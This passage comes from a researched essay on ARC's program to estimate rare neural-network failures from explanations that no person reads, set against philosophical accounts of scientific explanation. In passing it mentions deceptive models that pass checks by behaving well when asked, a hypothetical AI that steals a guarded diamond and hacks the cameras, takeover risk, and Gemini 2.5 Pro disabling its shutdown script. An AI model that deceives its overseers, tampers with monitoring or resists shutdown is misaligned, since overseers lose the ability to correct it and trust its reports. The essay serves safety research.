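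ARC reached this version after rejecting simpler ones. It first proved a version about graphs with far too many triangles, and two other researchers extended it to polygons and permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be interesting and turned to circuits, starting with those that output 1 on every input. This failed as a test of explanations because V could ignore the message and run the circuit on a few random inputs. The behaviour was also unsurprising, since many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output on every input.

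The best direct evidence for the conjecture comes from small reversible circuits. ARC sampled from those with property P and found that the reason they had it was obvious at a glance. This supports the conjecture for circuits small enough for people to check, but a large circuit might have the property for a reason that takes far longer to state. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argues that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If so, refuting a stronger version would also cast doubt on the original.

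Critics in the same comments doubt that surprising facts always have reasons. Some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and most facts about simple programs seem to have no explanation shorter than running the program. A program that stops after exactly 100 steps may just happen to do so. Hilton replies that the principle does not cover such facts, because it applies only to coincidences so unlikely that we should not expect to find even one among all statements of the same length. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them should happen for no reason.

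This reply deals with the program that stops after 100 steps, but it does not show that every sufficiently improbable fact has a reason. According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. If it were refuted, ARC might give up on explaining neural networks and change direction, unless the refutation relied on a technical flaw in the conjecture's wording.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle whether good explanations of neural networks exist or can be found. The conjecture allows a message as long as the square of the circuit's size, which would be 10²⁴ symbols for a network with a trillion weights. ARC suspects that a message not much longer than the circuit is enough. The conjecture also provides no way to find the message.

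### Facts with no reason inside the network

*Returning to ARC* describes the claim that explanations can be found as a much riskier bet than the claim that they exist. Christiano's argument that they can be found is that people have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting mathematical phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated phenomena in the form of trained networks, so it might also find their explanations. The record in mathematics may be too encouraging, since mathematicians tend to study questions that seem to have good answers.

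Matolcsi's objections mostly concern this second claim. He begins with the language of explanations, pointing out that nobody has created a formal language for heuristic arguments, although proofs have had one for more than a century. He thinks creating one would revolutionise mathematics, and he expects a different problem to be even harder.

When GPT-2 receives the word "Barack", it outputs "Obama". The full reason involves the 2008 election and the history that led to it, none of which is in the network. The network stores only the resulting fact, along with an enormous number of others learned in training. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it may take anything as given, it could include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which is also how a deceptive model would behave. Matolcsi saw no good way to separate the facts an explanation may assume from those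 it must explain.

One reply is that gradient descent already chooses which facts to compress and which to memorise, without researchers specifying them. A network has too few weights to memorise every fact about falling fruit, so it learns something general about falling, but it does memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". If researchers could set up the search for explanations in the same way, the search might take as given only what the network had memorised. The objection is that training optimises only for performance. An explanation must reveal scheming even if the scheming doesn't affect performance, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect it either.

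ARC gave a bolder reply in 2026. It had once expected to treat some logical facts as given, such as a chess queen being worth about nine pawns, but it no longer accepts any unexplained facts about the computation itself. It now thinks an estimator should be able to work out how much less likely a given chess network is to win after losing its queen, and more accurately than by playing out games with the same amount of computation. ARC takes only facts about the outside world as given, and prefers the simplest ones that are enough to derive the network's performance. A search that favours simple facts could choose "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of the network, but not "the model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the whole model.

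This draws a much clearer line between facts and explanations, but ARC acknowledges that it also makes the plan look much more ambitious. An ARC researcher had earlier conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem of facts learned from data.

### What to explain, and with how much effort

A search for explanations also has limited resources. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two facts. Gravity would explain both better. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the part of the model that could cause a disaster. Matolcsi's colleagues considered working backwards from a detector of catastrophic actions, to focus the search on whatever affects the detector, but they had no method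 for doing this.

ARC now believes it can avoid most of this problem. The advice would record all the structure that training has put into the model but leave out the endless unstructured details, which the estimator would work out by computing for longer when a question required it. ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to learn. It proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, since the loss was gradient descent's only source of information about the world.

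A model's behaviour also depends on things outside its weights, such as search engines and the people it talks to. Matolcsi imagines a model that fails whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. It may not be possible to tell from the model's weights which rate is closer to the truth.

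ARC proposes learning about the data by sampling and analysing the model by deduction. For example, it would learn from experience that a calculator gives accurate results, then take that as given when deducing what the model does. This works well for common patterns but may not help with three properties so rare that no sample contains them together. ARC then lowers its standard and requires only that an estimate reflect whatever correlations the model has picked up. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it would make the estimates much less useful for predicting ordinary misbehaviour. He adds that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what "as well as the model knows" was supposed to mean.

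To show how much ARC is attempting, Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is to write at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you" when given ten random words from a dictionary. A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there.

Another objection concerns explanations that refer to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, and they rarely need a more detailed explanation. Similarly, if an AI guards a diamond, the explanation of why the cameras show the diamond might be that the AI is competent and wants them to show it. But that would also be true if the AI had stolen the diamond and hacked the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI delegates the job to another AI. ARC agrees that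 its method would then leave people uncertain about the second AI, and it does not promise that an aligned AI will build only aligned successors.

Matolcsi's last worry is that developers first train a language model to predict text and only later train it to do particular jobs, so ARC would have to explain the early training in a form that it could adapt to any later behaviour. If a company kept building on an old base model whose training ARC had not observed, the company might have to train a new one from scratch.

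### What the advice might be

The replies assume that ARC can write down a network's structure in a form that an estimator can use. One proposal is to compress the network. If a network contains two identical halves, a shorter description can store one half and an instruction to copy it. An estimator that treats the halves as independent will make mistakes that it would avoid by starting from the shorter description. *Competing with sampling* extends this into a two-step plan. Researchers would first find an estimator that works without advice on any program that cannot be shortened in this way. For every other program, the advice would be a shorter version that quickly rebuilds the original, and the estimator would work on the shorter version. Neyman says it is unclear whether a training run long enough to create a structure also leaves enough time to find the compression.

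A longer description of a network can be more useful than the shortest one. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, had no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. But using them as a description would mean repeating the entire training run. ARC's June 2026 overview suggests that the advice could be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

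The overview also draws on a measure called sophistication, which separates structure from randomness. For example, any program that reproduces the exact sequence of a million flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time needs about 880,000 bits, but almost all of those bits record the random outcomes. The only structure is that the flips are random with a 70% chance of heads. Advice that captures a network's structure in this sense would describe a distribution from which the network's weights look like a typical draw, so that methods for random networks would work on it.

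A third proposal is to record information during training. Wu and colleagues think that estimators for trained networks, and for networks chosen by an adversary, will probably need access to the process that produced those networks. Cryptographic obfuscation is another reason not to rely on the finished weights. Winer, who wrote the overview, suspects that the proposals are connected, because a record of training also describes how to produce the network, but he says ARC does not fully understand the connection.

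None of these proposals yet works on a non-trivial trained network. Winer calls the ideas half-baked and says this is because ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". He thinks continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

ARC's closest attempt involves a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Low-order cumulants are no longer enough, because training can make the higher-order ones larger. ARC instead supplies tables of numbers that describe the network as a polynomial in its inputs, and believes it could learn these tables while the network trains. When ARC reported this work in 2025, it had not finished the next step, turning the tables into an estimate by efficiently summing an infinite series.

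In August 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC still could not explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. In a comment on his announcement, an entrant in ARC's estimation contest claimed to have calculated the exact accuracy of the 432-weight AlgZoo network (about 95.3%) from its weights. The code was private, so others could not check the method or test it on larger networks.

### Christiano's odds

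Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that they are practical to find below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to automatically and efficiently find explanations of models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

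Matolcsi thinks the ambitious plan has roughly zero chance of succeeding, and recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. These numbers are personal judgements by people who chose to lead the project or to leave it. Christiano's argument for the work holds even if success is unlikely. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could bring a relative reduction of a couple of per cent in the risk of an AI takeover, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and he thinks few other projects could reduce it as much.

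He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, by August 2027. He says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. ARC is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training does.

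## Must an explanation be understood by a person?

ARC hopes to build an estimator that could calculate a model's failure rate from an explanation that no person has read. Whether this would count as understanding the model depends on what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have debated that question since at least 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published an influential account of scientific explanation. Part of the debate concerns events that happen only with some probability, and developers describe a model's failures in the same way.

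### Likely and unlikely events

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, traces Hempel's work to the single principle that an explanation is an argument showing that an event "was to be expected". Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness*, contrasts deductive-nomological explanations, in which laws and particular facts guarantee the event, with inductive-statistical ones, which only make it very probable. A deductive explanation of why a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow is that it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts do so. A statistical explanation of why Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection is that he took penicillin, which almost always clears up such infections quickly.

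Salmon found arguments that meet Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. For example, someone could argue that Jones got over his cold in a week because he took vitamin C, since nearly everyone who takes it recovers that quickly. The premises are true, but colds clear up just as fast without it. The same problem arises even when the outcome is certain. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite facts that are relevant to the event, whether or not they make it probable.

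In 1969 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that Hempel's account leaves improbable events unexplained. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrates the problem with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's account we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, although the same kind of spin produces both. Jeffrey held that we understand the process, so "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". He made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain, but Railton saw no reason for this exception.

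Railton also wanted more than a correct probability. A nucleus of uranium-238 lasts 6.5 billion years on average, so its decay at any particular moment is extremely improbable. Railton explains such a decay in three steps:

1. Derive from physical theory the law that gives every such nucleus its probability of decaying. The theory describes the mechanism, in which a particle escapes through an energy barrier that classical physics says it could never cross.
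2. Apply the law to this nucleus to deduce its probability of decaying in the period in question.
3. Add that, by chance, it did decay.

The derivation in the first step distinguishes an explanation from a good prediction. A falling barometer predicts bad weather but does not cause it. Citing the fall in air pressure is better, but Railton considers even this a poor explanation until someone describes how lower pressure changes the weather.

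### What this means for networks

The small network that subtracts 10 from its input and applies a ReLU illustrates these accounts. Anyone who tests it on a billion random inputs will almost certainly see only zeros. Those results give excellent reason to expect another zero, but they don't explain the zeros, and they wouldn't explain an output of 1 if it occurred. The formula explains both why an input of 3 gives 0 and why an input of 11 gives 1. By Jeffrey's and Railton's standards, then, a mechanism explains both common and rare outputs, while a sampled frequency explains neither. ARC similarly argues that sampling can show that there is some reason for a network's average output without revealing anything about that reason.

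This comparison needs a qualification, because Railton's 1978 account covers only processes that are random in themselves, such as radioactive decay. A network always gives the same output once its input and any random choices are fixed, and the probability in a failure rate comes from the input distribution D. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, discusses a similar case, a gas whose molecules follow deterministic laws. Statistics can help explain the gas's behaviour by showing that it would settle into much the same overall state from almost any starting arrangement of its molecules, but they cannot explain why it began in one of those arrangements. Similarly, an analysis of a network might explain which inputs lead to failure, but why those inputs arrive depends on things outside the network.

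Railton also allows that a correlation can be part of an explanation. Cotton mill workers who breathe air full of fibre have high rates of brown lung disease, and this correlation identifies a likely cause even if nobody knows how the fibre damages the lungs. Test results can be informative in the same way. If developers found that nearly all of a model's failures involved one kind of prompt, they would know where to look for a cause, which they could not learn from an overall failure rate of 0.2%.

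James Woodward (2025) argues in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* that a probability, however high, never explains a single event. He says quantum mechanics explains why uranium has its probability of decaying, but not why a particular nucleus decayed. On his view, an explanation shows what would have had to be different for the result to be different. He discusses paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, though in the example only about a quarter of them do. Syphilis explains why a patient, Jones, has paresis because he would not have developed it without syphilis, and the figure of a quarter plays no part in that explanation.

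Woodward also separates evidence from explanation. If a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, that is good evidence that its probability of heads is about 0.7, but neither fact has to explain the other. A tester's estimate of a failure rate is likewise evidence of the rate, but explaining the rate requires showing what it depends on.

Explaining a model's behaviour does not always require looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped disabling its shutdown script once researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority. Comparing its behaviour before and after the change showed that the behaviour depended on what the prompt said about priority. By Woodward's standard, experiments like this can explain behaviour, but a single measurement of how often the behaviour occurs cannot.

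Other philosophers require an explanation to describe a mechanism, meaning parts and activities organised so that together they produce the behaviour. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out this view in 2000, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that it describes what interpretability researchers are looking for. The circuit that closes a quotation fits this view well, since researchers can say what each of its main parts does. ARC's estimates fit less well, because advice that listed millions of correlations might be enough to derive a probability from the network's structure, as Railton wanted, without identifying any part that has a function.

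### Whether an explanation needs a reader

None of these accounts makes an explanation depend on who can follow it. Railton, for example, describes an "ideal explanatory text" that would contain every causal link leading to an event and a derivation of every law involved, at every level of detail. Such a text could be infinitely long, and nobody could ever write it down. The explanations scientists actually give are useful because they convey information about parts of it.

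This supports ARC's claim that an explanation can be complete and correct even if it is far too large for anyone to read. But Railton's account of understanding is more demanding. People understand an event to the extent that they could, in principle, produce any part of the ideal text. The ability can be spread across a community, with a chemist supplying one part and a geologist another. An estimator that returns only a number does not give people this ability.

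Some philosophers tie explanation to an audience and its interests. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) discusses Salmon's objection that a purely audience-based account leaves out objective relevance. The vitamin C explanation would be wrong even if it satisfied someone who believed in vitamin C.

Henk de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* treats understanding as a skill. In his account, scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. Someone who knows that a model closes Python lists by averaging their opening brackets has this skill, because they can see immediately that a longer list will weaken the signal. With only an accurate but unreadable estimator, a person would have to think of testing long lists, then run the estimator on them.

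### The case for explanations that nobody reads

ARC aims for a full understanding held by an algorithm, whereas nearly all other interpretability research, ARC says, seeks a partial understanding held by people. Its main argument is that models are too large for a person to understand fully. Even Anthropic's one-layer language model has about 331 million connections between tokens and features, and a person reading one per second without sleeping would need more than ten years. An explanation short enough to read in an afternoon has to omit almost all of these connections, possibly including the cause of a rare failure.

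People can also feel that they understand something when they do not. Heap, Lawson and colleagues, for example, obtained plausible descriptions for features of random networks. An estimator at least gives a number that researchers can compare with the true value when the event is common enough to measure.

### The case for a human reader

If nobody reads an explanation, people have to trust the estimator that uses it. This can be reasonable. Mathematicians accept some computer-checked proofs that nobody has read in full, because the core of the checking program is small enough to inspect and rejects any invalid step. ARC's estimator might not offer the same protection, since it may have to accept advice that it cannot verify. ARC considered a version that checks its advice, but this would multiply the time the estimator needs by the length of the network's description. For a network with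 a billion weights, that factor is at least a billion, and ARC does not expect this to be feasible.

People could instead rely on the estimator's track record. But this would be the kind of inductive evidence ARC wants to avoid, because people would have to trust the estimator on failures too rare to measure based on its success with more common ones. A theorem about the estimator would be a better reason to trust it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues have proved one for wide random networks, but there is no such theorem for the trained networks that matter.

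Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a similar problem with predictions from an oracle. An oracle gives no reasons, so we can believe it only for external reasons, such as how often it has been right before. They argue that interpretability researchers should want reasons that come from the content of a model's computation. ARC's estimator would use that content, but the people who relied on it would still have only external reasons to believe it, as with an oracle.

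People also have to decide what counts as a failure. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each withhold information. The first hides from regulators that a model can write malware, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A failure detector that flagged all withheld information would count all three as failures. Even if an estimator calculated the resulting failure rate perfectly, developers who trained the model to reduce it would remove two useful safeguards.

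This example shows that people need some insight into what a model does and why it matters, but not that they need to read the whole network, because they could tell these cases apart from a few conversations. The stronger argument for readable explanations is that they can lead people to questions nobody had thought to ask, while an estimator only estimates the quantity someone specifies. Readable findings can also carry over to other models, whereas ARC's advice would describe one set of weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues studied list-closing in a sparse model, and the failure they predicted also occurred in ordinary models.

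People could still learn a good deal from an estimator if they could run it many times with little compute. They could vary the context and see how the failure rate changed, which is the kind of information Woodward considers explanatory. However, ARC's matching sampling principle guarantees accuracy only on average over random contexts, and an investigator might unintentionally choose contexts where the failure rate is unusually hard to estimate.

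### How philosophers of interpretability divide

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour in its internal computations, and that researchers can extract it. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs. A table of all 49 sums modulo 7 gives the same answers as a network that adds by rotating around a circle, but only the rotation account describes what happens inside the network.

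An explanation can be faithful without anyone understanding it, because an exact copy of the network would be perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add that explanations compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it. Compression alone doesn't ensure this, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, examines what else makes one explanation better than another. Machines can partly measure some of these qualities, such as simplicity, for example by counting the steps in a compact proof, but a short proof might still be incomprehensible.

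Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise beyond their training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if this conjecture is false. The principle could hold even if people cannot understand these algorithms yet, and Ayonrinde has separately proposed ways to teach people the concepts that machines use.

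Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct explanation. When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder, a feature often splits into several narrower ones, and many researchers take this as a sign that they have not found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. The best way to divide up a network may depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They add that mechanisms exist at every level, so circuit research does not commit anyone to the reductionism that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise.

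If this is right, a readable circuit and an unreadable set of advice could both be good explanations of the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree on one point, arguing that each network has a unique ideal explanation. The small XOR network with 45,543 explanations is evidence for the pluralists, because many of those explanations matched the network's internal activations as well as its outputs. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that most of the 45,543 were incomplete descriptions of one underlying computation.

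### A dispute about words or about facts

Part of this disagreement is about the word "understanding". Suppose ARC succeeded completely and had an estimator that gave accurate failure rates for any trained network, using advice that nobody could read. ARC would say that the algorithm understood the network, while De Regt's account implies that nobody did. Both sides could agree about everything the estimator could do and disagree only about the use of the word. The definition by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues requires usable knowledge of a network's mechanisms, but does not settle whether a person must have that knowledge.

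The disagreement is also partly about facts. ARC expects most of the structure in large networks to be too complicated for people to follow, while the Principle of Explanatory Optimism implies that people can follow the parts that generalise. The evidence so far is mixed. People can follow the whole algorithm for modular addition, but ARC's researchers could not fully understand a network with only 432 weights, either by reading it or by their own more formal standard.

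Explanatory optimism could also be true without helping much with rare failures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, which the principle does not cover. If dangerous failures come mainly from these, a person could understand everything about a model that the principle does cover and still not predict the failures.

The two sides also disagree about how useful human insight will be when circumstances change. An experiment could test this by giving one group of engineers a readable account of a model and another group an estimator that accurately predicts the model's behaviour on its original inputs. Both groups would then try to predict how the model would fail on a kind of input neither had seen.
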